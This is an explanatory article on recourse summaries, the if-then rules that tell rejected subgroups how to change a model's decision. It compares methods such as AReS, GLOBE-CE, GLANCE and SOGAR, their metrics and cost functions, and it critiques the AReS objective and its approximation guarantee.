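# Rule-based recourse summaries: if-then rules that tell population subgroups how to change a model's decision

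## What is a recourse summary?

A recourse summary is a short set of if-then rules about people whom a predictive model has rejected. Each rule picks out a subgroup of these people and gives a change to their recorded features, such as income, debt or years in a job, that would reverse the decision for most of them. A bank might use one to check whether its lending model makes approval harder to get for foreign workers than for citizens. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced the first method for producing such summaries, AReS (Actionable Recourse Summaries), and other researchers have since proposed several more. Nearly all tests of these methods have used tabular data on credit, bail, income and employment.

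### One applicant, then a thousand

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. A counterfactual explanation for this person would be that the model would have approved them if they had earned £45,000 and everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), the source of this example, proposed such explanations in a debate about European data protection law. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that certain variables had when the model returned its score, and other values that would have led to a different score with all remaining variables unchanged. Ideally, the change is the smallest that would lead to the different score. These explanations are meant for individuals, to help them understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They can do so without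 describing the model's internals, which may involve millions of variables and which the owner may want to keep secret.

That definition allows explanations such as "if you were 40 instead of 25". In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) therefore defined the narrower concept of recourse. A person has recourse if they can obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model by changing actionable features, meaning features that are open to change. Age is a fixed feature. A doctorate is only partly actionable, since people can gain one but not lose it. A person could change their marital status, but Ustun and colleagues list it among the features that should not count as actionable.

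An action, in this vocabulary, is a specified set of feature changes. Finding the best one for a person with features *x* means solving

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*),

where *f* is the model, +1 is the favourable output, *A*(*x*) is the set of actions open to this person, and the cost is a number standing for how hard the action is. If no action satisfies the conditions, the person has no recourse, and for the linear models that Ustun and colleagues studied their software can prove it. In one of their credit models the obstacle was a feature recording whether the applicant had ever defaulted on a loan. They pointed out that a developer could record recent defaults instead, and so leave those applicants a way back.

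A person can often change a model's decision in more than one way. In a made-up example from the same work, a rejected applicant can cut the number of credit cards from five to three, cut debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

If a thousand rejected applicants each get such a list, each of them knows what to do, but the bank still doesn't know how its model treats women compared with men. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) objects to simply collecting individual explanations because the full set is too large for anyone to read. Reading only one or two doesn't solve the problem. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) points out that one person's explanation can suggest that a model is free of bias against a group when the model is biased overall.

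Rawal and Lakkaraju computed a recourse for each individual, averaged these within each subgroup, and found that the resulting summaries were wrong and misleading. For example, suppose half of a group would win approval by earning £10,000 more, and the other half by paying off £4,000 of debt. The average advice is to earn £5,000 more and pay off £2,000, which may work for none of them.

Recourse costs can still be aggregated across people. Ustun and colleagues ran their search for each rejected person in a standard German data set of 1,000 loan applicants and compared the costs for men and women with similar predicted risk. The costs could differ between the sexes even though the model did not use gender as an input. Such a difference is a useful warning for a bank, but a distribution of costs doesn't show what the women would have to do differently from the men. For that, the bank needs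 the actions themselves, in a form short enough to read.

### A summary, row by row

Rawal and Lakkaraju produced the following summary for a small neural network that decides who is a good customer, using the same German credit data. The wording is plainer than the original, but the content is the same.

| Outer "if": which subgroup | Inner "if": present state | "Then": state that would bring approval |
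|---|---|---|
| Men who are not foreign workers | Missed payments, critical loans | No critical loans; the missed payments can stay |
| Men who are not foreign workers | Unemployed, critical loans, no guarantor | No critical loans and a guarantor; still unemployed |
| Men who are foreign workers | Unskilled job, held for a year or less | Skilled job, held for four years or more |
| Men who are foreign workers | Unemployed, no guarantor, no co-applicant | A job, a guarantor and a co-applicant |
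| Women | Unmarried, no house | Married and owning a house |
| Women | Employed, with a guarantor, no co-applicant | A co-applicant as well |

The first row applies to male applicants who are not foreign workers. If such an applicant has missed payments and has loans marked as critical in the data, getting rid of the critical loans would get him approved, even with the missed payments still on his record.

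The table covers the affected people, meaning everyone in the data to whom the model gives the unfavourable output. The outer condition is the subgroup descriptor. The inner "if" and the "then" form a recourse rule, which Rawal and Lakkaraju define as a pair (*c*, *c*′), where *c* describes the present state and *c*′ the state to reach. Both must include exactly the same features, which is why the missed payments appear on both sides of the first row, and at least one value must differ. The whole summary is a set of triples (*q*, *c*, *c*′), where *q* is the subgroup descriptor, and a rule applies to a person who satisfies both *q* and *c*.

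A summary can therefore leave people out. A married woman without a job satisfies neither of the two rules for women, so the table has no advice for her.

Some summaries have only one level. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) presents SOGAR, the most recent method, which divides the affected people into subgroups and gives each subgroup a single action, with no inner "if". The paper's example of an action is to raise income by $5,000 and ask for a loan that is $20,000 smaller. This action specifies changes to a person's current values, while a rule in the AReS format specifies the values to reach.

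Most of the methods need only black-box access, which means submitting any feature values and seeing the output, without knowing how the model works inside. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) names two settings where this is realistic: a legal dispute in court, and a company stress-testing a component before selling the product.

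An auditor might suspect unequal treatment from the table, because an unemployed man who is not a foreign worker can apparently get his loan without finding a job, while an unemployed foreign worker needs a job, a guarantor and a co-applicant. The suspicion may be right, but the two rules start from different states (one man has critical loans, the other lacks a co-applicant), and the table does not show how many people each row covers or for how many of them the change works. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend printing the accuracy beside each rule, which their own example lacks, and investigating any suspicious pattern further before anyone acts on it. The first rule for women also makes marriage part of the route to a loan, a kind of change that Ustun and colleagues would exclude.

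### How recourse rules differ from descriptive rules

People commonly used if-then rules to explain models long before using them for recourse. Most such rules only describe what the model outputs, but they look much like recourse rules.

The AReS format descends directly from the one in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), which used health records of about 33,000 people and a model that classifies each as depressed or healthy. Both formats use sets of triples in which the first element describes a subgroup and the second adds a further condition, but they differ in the third. In the 2017 paper, the third element is the label the model gives to people in the subgroup who meet the condition, such as "depressed". In a recourse rule, it is a new state for the person, and the favourable output is implied.

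This change in format alters what makes a rule correct. Checking a descriptive rule means finding the people who satisfy its conditions and counting how many of them the model labels differently. Checking a recourse rule means taking the affected people who satisfy its conditions, replacing their feature values with the ones in the "then" part, running the model on these hypothetical records, and counting how many it still rejects.

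The counterfactual rule is an intermediate form. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) notes that counterfactual rules have the same structure as ordinary decision rules and differ only in the consequence. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant aged 22 who has no job and no car and wants to borrow 10,000. The descriptive rule for this person denies loans to applicants who are 25 or under, have no job, and ask for more than 5,000. Two counterfactual rules grant loans, one to people over 25 who borrow 5,000 or less and the other to clerks who own a car.

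The applicant can only partly work out the remedy from the "deny" rule. Breaking any one of its three conditions takes the applicant outside that rule, but another rule may still lead to a rejection, and in the example the first route to approval combines a smaller loan with a higher age. A counterfactual rule also need not be a recourse rule, because it may call for a change the person cannot act on. The applicant can do nothing about being 22 except wait. In another example from Guidotti and colleagues, on the risk scores that American courts use for defendants, one of the counterfactuals is a different race. That is an alarming and valuable finding for someone studying the model, since it indicates that race affects the score, but it is useless as advice to the defendant.

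### What the summaries are for, and who wants them

Rawal and Lakkaraju intended recourse summaries for vetting a model before deployment. Individual explanations come too late for this because they go to people whom a deployed model has already rejected. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's example, a loan manager wants to know how recourse differs between foreign workers and everyone else. The manager enters foreign-worker status, and the method builds its subgroup descriptors from that feature alone. If the manager enters no feature, the method finds subgroups by itself.

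The other use is planning a measure for a whole group. An organisation or a government, rather than the affected people, carries out the action and pays for it, for example by running a training programme or lowering the interest on loans. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example of why the choice of measure matters. A company's model picks candidates for promotion by how efficiently they work and by the value of the contracts they lead. In one cluster of rejected employees, a course that raises efficiency would reverse the decision for two-thirds of one racial group but for nobody in the other, whose members need bigger contracts instead. If every employee could choose an action individually, reversing the decision would be equally hard for both groups, and this difference in who benefits from the course would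 stay hidden.

An organisation that assigns measures in this way also has to justify who gets what. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Explanation Trees* that when a method assigns actions to many people at once, the reasons for each assignment should be open to inspection and should not contradict one another. *DISCOVER* (2026) also addresses the need for population-level measures, but instead of using rules, it searches for a changed distribution of the whole group's features.

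There is less evidence that practitioners want recourse summaries than the literature suggests. The main source is *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022), which reports half-hour interviews with 26 people who regularly use explanation tools. Fourteen were doctors who also do research, and 12 were policy researchers who study models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Twenty-one of the interviewees disliked how little existing tools offered at the level of subgroups, and 24 called improvement there important. But they were talking about subgroup explanations in general, not recourse rules, and slightly more of them (25) wanted to be able to hold a conversation with the model. Lakkaraju is also a co-author of AReS. Ley and colleagues cite these interviews when they write of a growing desire among practitioners for global summaries.

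Lenders have also shown some interest. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) was written by five researchers at J.P. Morgan's AI research group. It presents its rule-based method as a way to give customers a range of options and to analyse a model's behaviour and its fairness towards subgroups.

A loan manager with a table like the one above still has three questions. How did the program choose these six rules from the huge number it could have written? How many people did it leave out, or give harder changes, to keep the list so short? If the rows for two groups differ, what does that show about the model?

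## Why can a few rules not be effective and cheap for everyone?

Suppose a lending model approves everyone whose income reaches a certain threshold. Ten applicants fall short by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 8 and 8 thousand pounds, and only the last two are self-employed. If an auditor summed up their options in a single rule, "earn £2,000 more" would get four of them approved and "earn £4,000 more" would get eight. The rule would have to be "earn £8,000 more" to work for all ten, and that is at least twice the increase needed by the eight who are not self-employed.

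With two rules, "£8,000 more for the self-employed, £4,000 more for the rest", the advice still works for everybody, and the average increase falls from £8,000 to £4,800. Individual advice would lower the average to £3,600, but it needs five different actions for ten people, and a real lender has thousands of applicants who differ in far more than income. Below, "+4" means earning £4,000 more, and costs in this example are in thousands of pounds.

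### How to score a summary

Let *A* be the set of affected people, *C* the people in *A* to whom the summary gives some advice, and *S* the people in *C* whose output becomes favourable when they follow it. Writing |*A*| for the number of people in *A*, the first three measures are

coverage = |*C*| / |*A*|

success rate = |*S*| / |*C*|

effectiveness = |*S*| / |*A*| = coverage × success rate.

If *a*ₓ is the action that the summary gives to person *x*, there are two common ways to average the cost:

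mean cost over successes = (1/|*S*|) × the sum of cost(*a*ₓ; *x*) over everyone in *S*

mean cost over everyone advised = (1/|*C*|) × the sum of cost(*a*ₓ; *x*) over everyone in *C*.

Size is the number of rules or actions in the summary.

Two summaries can be equally effective but differ in a way that matters to the people affected. "+4 for everyone" has a coverage of 100% and a success rate of 80%. "+4 for employees", which gives no advice to the self-employed, has a coverage of 80% and a success rate of 100%. Both have an effectiveness of 80%. But under the first summary, the two self-employed people raise their income by £4,000 a year and the model rejects them again, while under the second they at least know that the summary has no advice for them.

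Researchers use different names for these quantities, and the same word can mean different things. The table includes T-CREx, J.P. Morgan's rule-based method, which differs most from the others.

| Method and source | What "coverage" means | Name for effectiveness | Whose costs go into the mean | How size is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReS, Rawal and Lakkaraju | People who meet the conditions of some rule | "Recourse accuracy" | Successes only | Rules |
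| GLOBE-CE, Ley and colleagues | Effectiveness | "Coverage" | Successes only | Directions of change |
| GLANCE, Kavouras and colleagues | Effectiveness | "Effectiveness" | Successes only | Actions |
| T-CREx, Bewley and colleagues | Not used | None | No mean; each pairing of a person with a rule has a cost | Distinct rules per test record ("consistency") |
| SOGAR, Chatzis and colleagues | People who receive an action | One minus "recourse loss", as a share | All affected people | Leaves of a tree, one action each |

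A coverage of 80% in the AReS paper would mean that 80% of affected people get some advice, good or bad, whereas in the GLOBE-CE paper it means that 80% would get the favourable output.

"Accuracy" is even easier to misread. Rawal and Lakkaraju use it to mean the share of affected people who would be approved if they followed the advice. A T-CREx rule describes a target region, such as "income above £45,000 and no other loans", and its accuracy is the share of records already in that region that receive the favourable output from the model. Its "feasibility" is the share of all records that lie in the region. Neither figure measures how many rejected people would be approved if they moved into the region. Chatzis and colleagues measured that separately on a data set about employees leaving their jobs. With a neural network as the model, T-CREx rules with a required accuracy of 90% failed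 for 77% of the affected people.

### Whose costs go into the average

Suppose the auditor misjudges the self-employed and tells them to earn £6,000 more, while the other eight get "+4" as before. The two self-employed applicants do so, and the model still rejects them. The average cost is 4 over the eight successes and 4.4 over all ten people. The lower figure excludes the effort of the two rejected applicants, so it would still be 4 if the summary had told them to earn £7,900 more.

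A summary's mean cost counts only the people it helps, so it is most misleading when the summary helps few people, because those closest to the threshold succeed first. "+1 for everyone" gets only two of the ten approved, at a mean cost of 1, compared with 4.8 for the pair of rules that works for all ten. Kavouras and colleagues point out this effect in the GLANCE paper, and their results include a clear example. On census data, with a neural network that predicts whether people have a high income, Fast AReS (Ley and colleagues' faster version of AReS) had a mean cost of 1.0 and an effectiveness of 12%. One of the two GLANCE algorithms helped everyone at a mean cost of 4.6, so comparing costs alone would favor the summary that helps far fewer people.

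Chatzis and colleagues add up costs over all affected people, including those who make the recommended change and still don't get a different decision. This is the better way to judge how much effort a summary requires of a population, though low-cost advice that fails still brings the average down. In one of their tests, AReS had the lowest cost of any method, 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but failed for 97% of the affected people. However researchers average the costs, the result means little unless they also report effectiveness.

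### From one action for all to one for each

Kanamori and colleagues, who proposed Counterfactual Explanation Trees (CET), proved two propositions about sharing actions, which Chatzis and colleagues restate. The first is that giving one action to the whole affected population can be arbitrarily costly when some people are far from the model's decision boundary, the line between rejection and approval. If one of the self-employed applicants were £80,000 short instead of £8,000, a single rule that worked for all ten would have to require £80,000 from everyone, including the person who needs £1,000. The cost would rise without limit as that applicant's shortfall grew. This is why recourse summaries let an action fail for some people.

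*A Two-Stage Algorithm for Cost-Efficient Multi-instance Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Gregoriades, 2024) gives the exact cost of a shared action in a simple case, where the model is linear and cost is the length of the change. If everyone's own best change points in the same direction, the lowest-cost action that works for all of them has a cost equal to the highest individual cost. The ten applicants fit this case because each needs only more income, and the shared action costs 8 because that is the largest increase any of them needs.

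When people need different kinds of change, a shared action can cost even more. Suppose one applicant could win approval only by earning £4,000 more and another only by owing £4,000 less. An action that works for both must include both changes. If the costs add up, that action costs 8, twice what either person needs. Kavouras and colleagues give a similar two-person example where the best shared action is not the best one for either person. They conclude that picking a few of the best individual actions is not a reliable way to build a summary, because those actions may not include a good compromise.

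Artelt and Gregoriades also used real records of 1,467 employees to search for a single change that would reverse all of a model's unfavourable predictions. The change they found worked for 98% of the people with unfavourable predictions, but it altered 73% of the features. They then computed each person's own best change, grouped people whose changes pointed in similar directions, and searched again within each group. The new changes worked for everyone but still altered 55% of the features, far more than anyone could be expected to change. On law school admission records, the same grouping only reduced the share of features altered from 67% to 64%.

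The second, more encouraging proposition is that allowing more subgroups can never make the best achievable cost or effectiveness worse. This is because if the auditor splits a subgroup in two, both halves can keep the action they already had, so a new action is worth adopting only if it improves on the old one.

In the example of the ten applicants, the gains from adding subgroups shrink quickly. Suppose the data contain the features needed to separate people by their shortfall. With one subgroup, the lowest mean cost that still helps everyone is 8. It falls to 4.8 with two subgroups, 4.0 with three, 3.8 with four, and 3.6 with five, which matches the individual figure. The first split gives most of the reduction because it separates the two outliers from the rest. Rawal and Lakkaraju found a similar pattern in recourse accuracy on three data sets about credit, bail and reoffending, where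 it stopped improving at roughly 10 to 15 rules.

A separate rule for the two applicants who are £8,000 short is possible only if they have something else in common that a short condition can pick out. Otherwise, the auditor would again have to ask everyone for £8,000 or leave those two without a rule that works for them.

The proposition is also about the best possible action for each subgroup, which a program may not find. When Artelt and Gregoriades grouped the employees by how similar their records were, instead of by the changes they needed, the advice worked for 95% of them, down from 98%. The guarantee covers only the people in the data used to choose the actions, so an action chosen for a subgroup of three may work for those three but not for anyone who applies next year.

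### What one unit of cost stands for

In the example so far, cost is money. Real actions mix income, debts, job types and years of employment, so researchers have adopted several ways to measure their cost in a common unit.

The simplest measure of cost is the number of features that change. Artelt and Gregoriades report it as a share of all features. Bewley and colleagues subtract a rule's feasibility from the number of changed features, so if two rules change the same number, the one leading to the more populated region has the lower cost. Feasibility is never more than 1, so it mostly breaks ties. By this measure, earning £1,000 more has the same cost as earning £100,000 more if both lead into the same region.

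Counting bins takes the size of a change into account. Ley and colleagues divide the range of each numerical feature into ten equal bins and add 1 to the cost for each step from one bin to the next. Switching from one category to another, such as from renting to owning a home, also adds 1. Kavouras and colleagues do the same. Rawal and Lakkaraju also count bins, and add a separate cost for each feature based on how hard it is to change. They propose to learn these feature costs from people's judgements.

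SOGAR uses the maximum percentile shift,

cost(*a*; *x*) = max over features *j* of |*Q*ⱼ(*x*′ⱼ) − *Q*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)|,

where *x*′ is the person's record after the action and *Q*ⱼ(*v*) is the share of people in the data whose value for feature *j* is at most *v*. Moving from the 30th to the 70th percentile of income costs 0.4. If the action changes several features, only the largest shift counts.

Which of two actions is cheaper can depend on whether cost is measured in bins or percentiles. Suppose an applicant can get a loan either by raising income from £25,000 to £45,000 or by cutting debt from £90,000 to £60,000 and going from nine credit cards to seven. The raise crosses only one £20,000 bin but moves the applicant from the 30th to the 70th percentile, because incomes in the data run up to £200,000 and most people earn far less. The debt reduction crosses three bins but moves the applicant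 only from the 98th percentile to the 93rd, because few people have debts near the £100,000 maximum. Giving up two cards crosses two bins and moves the applicant from the 97th percentile to the 91st.

| Cost function | Raise income | Cut debt and cards | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed features | 1 | 2 | Raise income |
| Bins moved | 1 | 5 | Raise income |
| Maximum percentile shift | 0.40 | 0.06 | Cut debt and cards |

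Chatzis and colleagues prefer percentiles because the result does not depend on a feature's scale, and because they think it gives a realistic picture of effort. The first reason is sound, but the second is doubtful in this case. Paying off £30,000 is hard, and it counts as 0.05 only because few people have debts of that size. Equal bins have the opposite fault, because a few very high earners stretch the scale until a large raise for an ordinary person looks like one small step. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried to solve how to estimate costs, and they use unit costs for lack of a better option.

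Taking the maximum also means some changes add no cost. If an action already moves someone 40 percentiles in income, also shifting their debt by 30 percentiles does not raise the action's cost. An action that combines the changes two people need has only the cost of its largest change, so sharing one action has a lower cost than it would if the costs were added up. SOGAR therefore needs a separate limit on the number of features an action may change, which is three by default.

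### Weights, limits and fronts

Even after the auditor chooses a cost function, someone must decide how much extra cost is acceptable to help one more person. This choice is unavoidable for a fixed set of subgroups. Requiring more successes rules out some of the available actions, so the lowest cost among the remaining actions either stays the same or rises.

Take the ten applicants again, with the self-employed and the rest as the two subgroups. Allow the summary to leave a subgroup without advice, at a cost of zero, and average over all ten people. Every summary worth considering is then in this table:

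| Advice for the rest | Advice for the self-employed | Effectiveness | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 0 |
| +1 | None | 20% | 0.8 |
| +2 | None | 40% | 1.6 |
| +3 | None | 60% | 2.4 |
| +4 | None | 80% | 3.2 |
| +4 | +8 | 100% | 4.8 |

Any other summary with these subgroups is dominated by one of the six, which does at least as well on both cost and the number of people helped, and better on at least one. For example, "+4 for everyone" helps 80% at a cost of 4, while the fifth row helps the same 80% at a cost of 3.2. The six rows form the Pareto front, so moving from one to another always improves one objective and worsens the other.

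The oldest way to choose is a weighted sum. AReS maximises a weighted combination of four terms for correctness, coverage and cost. CET minimises cost plus γ times the failures, where the user sets γ. For the ten applicants, with failures measured as a share of all ten, advising nobody is best when γ is below 4. The fifth row is best between 4 and 8, and the last row is best above 8. The three rows in between are never the outright best choice, although an auditor with a limited budget might want one of them. The switching points also depend on the unit, and become 4,000 and 8,000 if the auditor measures income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds. Kavouras and colleagues object to weighted sums for a related reason, that the objectives usually have no common measure.

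Even an equal weighting of cost and loss involves a value judgement. Chatzis and colleagues compare methods by "invalidity", the sum of cost and loss with γ set to 1, as Kanamori and colleagues did in their experiments. Cost here is the maximum percentile shift, so failing one person counts as much as moving one person from the bottom of a distribution to the top. A summary that does nothing scores 1. On the census data, with a neural network, GLOBE-CE changed the output for every affected person at a mean cost of 0.98, so it scored 0.98. By this measure, helping everyone at great effort is barely better than helping no one. That judgement comes from the choice of weight rather than from the data, and some auditors would accept it while others would not.

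The sum can also include a penalty for size. In slides on CET, Kanamori (2022) gives an upper bound of (γ + λ)/λ on the number of leaves in the best tree, where λ is the penalty per leaf. A tree with one leaf and no changes fails for everyone and scores γ + λ, so a tree whose leaf penalties alone exceed that cannot be the best. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.1, the best tree has at most 11 leaves.

The auditor can instead put a limit on one objective and optimise the others. Size is the natural one to limit, since people can more easily say how many rules they are willing to read than what a rule is worth. Rawal and Lakkaraju capped their summaries at 20 rules and 10 subgroup descriptors in their experiments, and Kavouras and colleagues gave each method at most four actions in their main comparison. A minimum effectiveness is also easy to understand, but the level chosen can determine who gets left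 out. If the auditor requires at least 80% at the lowest cost, the best summary is the fifth row of the table, which gives the self-employed no advice. If the auditor requires 81%, the self-employed do get advice, and the mean cost rises from 3.2 to 4.8.

Kavouras and colleagues used the same 80% figure as the minimum effectiveness they considered practical. All 15 Fast AReS summaries fell below this threshold and were excluded. When the threshold was not applied, one of their two algorithms dominated Fast AReS in only 1 of 15 comparisons, because a summary that helps very few people at very low cost is hard to beat on both effectiveness and cost. Excluding such summaries is sensible for anyone who wants advice for a whole population, though where to set the threshold is a matter of judgement.

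SOGAR computes the whole front for trees up to a chosen size, so users can see what they would give up for each further improvement before choosing a weight or a limit. Ley and colleagues do something similar for a single direction of change, plotting how many predictions change as the average cost rises. But a front can contain more summaries than an auditor will read. SOGAR returned 4,142 for one model of the census data. When Chatzis and colleagues needed a single summary to compare with the other methods, they chose the one with the lowest sum of cost and loss.

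## How did the first method build two-level rules?

AReS lists the conditions that are common in the data, combines them into candidate rules, and then searches for a small set of rules with a high score. Rawal and Lakkaraju took most of this design from the 2017 method for descriptive rules.

### From records to candidate rules

Take ten new loan applicants and a model that approves anyone who has a job and owes less than £10,000.

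| Applicant | Foreign worker | Job | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | £14,000 (high) | Rejected |
| 2 | Yes | No | £22,000 (high) | Rejected |
| 3 | Yes | No | £3,000 (low) | Rejected |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | £5,000 (low) | Approved |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | £2,000 (low) | Approved |
| 6 | No | No | £6,000 (low) | Rejected |
| 7 | No | No | £17,000 (high) | Rejected |
| 8 | No | Yes | £12,000 (high) | Rejected |
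| 9 | No | Yes | £4,000 (low) | Approved |
| 10 | No | Yes | £8,000 (low) | Approved |

AReS first sorts numerical features into bins. In this example, debt has two bins, "low" and "high", divided at £10,000. AReS then runs apriori, a standard algorithm for finding values that often occur together. The user sets a support threshold, the minimum share of records in which a combination must appear. If the threshold is 30%, a combination must appear in the records of at least three of the ten applicants.

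Apriori counts single values first. All six pass, since even the rarest, high debt, appears four times. It then counts the 12 pairs that combine two different features, and six of them pass:

- foreign worker and no job (3 applicants)
- foreign worker and low debt (3)
- citizen and job (3)
- citizen and low debt (3)
- no job and high debt (3)
- job and low debt (4)

Three values can be frequent together only if every pair among them is frequent. That leaves one combination to count, "citizen, job, low debt", and only two applicants have it, too few for it to be frequent. The algorithm stops with six single values and six pairs, for a total of 12 conditions.

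By default, AReS draws on this same list for all three parts of a rule: the outer "if", the inner "if" and the "then". Three choices from 12 conditions give 1,728 combinations. As in any recourse rule, the inner "if" and the "then" must use the same features and differ in at least one value. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2022), which reimplemented AReS, also requires the outer and inner "if" to use different features. Only 48 combinations meet both requirements. One of them is "for foreign workers: if no job and high debt, then job and low debt".

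A rule can be valid even if a person could not make the change it recommends. Twenty of the 48 rules include a change to foreign-worker status. A workflow diagram in the GLOBE-CE paper by Ley and colleagues includes a rule that changes the age of male foreign workers from their twenties to their thirties. Rawal and Lakkaraju rely on high costs for such features to keep these rules out of the summary. An auditor can reduce the problem by naming the feature to compare. If foreign-worker status is the only feature allowed in the outer "if", 12 rules remain, and none of them changes it.

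The "then" part of a rule must also meet the support threshold, so it has to be common in the data. No rule in the example has "job and high debt" as its "then" part, because only applicant 8 meets that condition. Rawal and Lakkaraju set the threshold at 1% in their experiments. Ley and colleagues found that AReS needs a very low threshold to perform well, which makes the list of candidates enormous. They also expect AReS to have trouble when a model rejects nearly everyone, because most common combinations of values then describe rejected people and few candidate rules lead to approval.

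### What the objective rewards

From the valid rules, AReS tries to choose the set *R* that maximises

λ₁(*U*₁ − failures) + λ₂ coverage + λ₃(*U*₃ − feature cost) + λ₄(*U*₄ − change).

The λs are weights, and the *U*s are constants large enough to keep each term from going below zero. The other quantities are as follows:

- Failures: for each rule, the number of affected people who meet its conditions and whom the model would still reject after the change, added up over all rules.
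- Coverage: the number of affected people to whom at least one rule applies.
- Feature cost: for each rule, the costs of the features it changes, added up over all rules. Rawal and Lakkaraju propose to estimate these costs from pairwise comparisons, using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model.
- Change: for each rule, the number of bins or categories moved, added up over all rules.

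The method limits the size of the summary to keep it readable. In the experiments, a summary could have at most 20 rules, seven conditions in the two "if" parts of a rule, and ten different subgroup descriptors.

Both cost terms weight every rule equally, regardless of how many people follow it. Suppose a summary tells 500 people to change three features each and five other people to change one each, for a total of 1,505 changes. If the 500 had the one-feature rule and the five had the three-feature rule, the total would be 515, yet AReS would give both summaries the same feature cost.

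The same weights can therefore limit feature cost strictly on a small data set but hardly at all on a large one. If every weight and every feature cost in the example is 1, adding the rule for foreign workers with no job and high debt raises coverage by two people. It also adds 2 to the feature cost and 2 to the change, so the score falls by 2. If the data held a hundred copies of each applicant, the same rule would raise coverage by 200 and the two penalties would still total 4, so the score would rise by 196.

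Coverage is also the only term that can improve when AReS adds a rule; the other three stay the same or get worse. A new rule therefore doesn't improve the score by helping people whom an existing rule covers but fails. Suppose the summary contains "for citizens: if no job, then job". This rule covers applicants 6 and 7 but works only for applicant 6, because applicant 7 also owes £17,000. A second rule, "for citizens: if no job and high debt, then job and low debt", would work for applicant 7. Adding it leaves coverage and failures unchanged and raises both costs, so the score falls. In a larger data set of the same kind, having both rules would improve the score only if the first applied just to citizens with low debt, so that the two no longer overlapped.

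If rules overlap, a person gets the one with the highest success rate among the people it applies to. Applicant 7 would get the second rule, which always works, instead of the first, which works half the time. But the objective doesn't include this tie-break, so it would still count applicant 7 as a failure of the first rule. The problem was small in the experiments, where only 0.5% to 1.5% of people met the conditions of more than one rule. The 2017 method of Lakkaraju and Caruana had an explicit penalty for overlapping rules, but AReS dropped that penalty.

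To choose the weights, Rawal and Lakkaraju set aside 5% of the data and started every weight λ at 100. They then lowered each weight in turn until the summary covered less than 95% of this sample, gave several rules to more than 2% of it, or failed for more than 15% of the rejected people in it. For the German credit data, 5% is only 50 applicants, most of whom are good customers.

### How the search works, and what its guarantee is worth

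Even the 48 rules in the small example can form about 44 trillion sets of up to 20 rules, so AReS cannot score them all. Instead, it uses a local search from *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints* (Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2009). The search starts with the single highest-scoring rule. At each step, it either deletes a rule or adds one while dropping up to *k* others, where *k* is the number of limits. It makes a change only if the score rises by more than a tiny fraction. When no such change remains, it sets the chosen rules aside and starts again with the rest. After *k* + 1 runs, it returns the best set found. With three limits, the search runs four times and can drop up to three rules when it adds one.

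Lee and colleagues proved that the result scores at least

ρ = 1 / (*k* + 2 + 1/*k* + δ)

times the maximum, where δ is a small positive number. The proof needs a score that is never negative and is submodular, meaning that a rule never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. Coverage has this property, since a new rule reaches fewer new people when other rules already cover many, and the remaining terms simply add up rule by rule. Each limit must also be a matroid, a condition explained below.

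Rawal and Lakkaraju derive a guarantee about correctness from this ratio. They write that if the model offers recourse to everyone, AReS gives incorrect recourse to at most a share 1 − ρ of the affected people. With three limits, ρ is below 1/(3 + 2 + 1/3), or about 0.19, so the advice could fail for about 81% of them and still meet the guarantee.

The proof reaches even this figure only by setting the maximum number of rules to one and the weights on coverage, feature cost and change to zero. With no weight on coverage, a summary containing no rules gets the maximum score, because it gives no one bad advice. Repeating the same algebra with the 20 rules used in the experiments gives an upper bound of about 16 failures per affected person, which excludes almost nothing.

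The ratio also means little for the full objective, because the constants make up so much of the score. *U*₁ is the number of affected people times the maximum number of rules, so with a limit of 20 rules it is 20 times the highest possible coverage. If failures and coverage have equal weights, an empty summary scores at least 20/21 of the maximum, or 95%, which is well above a guarantee of 19%.

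Another problem is that the limit on subgroup descriptors is not a matroid, although Rawal and Lakkaraju state that all three limits are, as the 2017 paper did. The counterexample below does not come from any of the papers. In a matroid, whenever one allowed set is smaller than another, some rule from the larger set can be added to the smaller one, which will still be allowed. Suppose a summary may have at most two different descriptors. Let set *A* contain one rule for subgroup *q*₁ and one for *q*₂, and let set *B* contain two rules for *q*₃ and one for *q*₄. Both sets are allowed and *B* is larger, but adding any rule from *B* to *A* would give *A* a third descriptor.

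This breaks a step in the proof by Lee and colleagues, which requires that a rule from another allowed set can be added by removing at most one rule for each limit. If a summary has two rules for *q*₁ and two for *q*₂, a rule for *q*₃ can be added only after removing both rules for *q*₁ or both for *q*₂. The ratio is therefore unproven for AReS in its general form.

It can be restored if the auditor names no more than ten descriptors in advance, because the summary then cannot exceed the limit on descriptors. The limit on conditions applies to each rule separately, so the program can remove rules that break it before the search. Only the limit on the number of rules then remains, and the ratio rises to about a quarter, though an empty summary would still satisfy it.

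Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that the approximate search, or a poor choice of weights, can produce spurious recourses that hide a real bias or suggest one that does not exist. They advise running AReS several times with different settings.

### How well the first summaries worked

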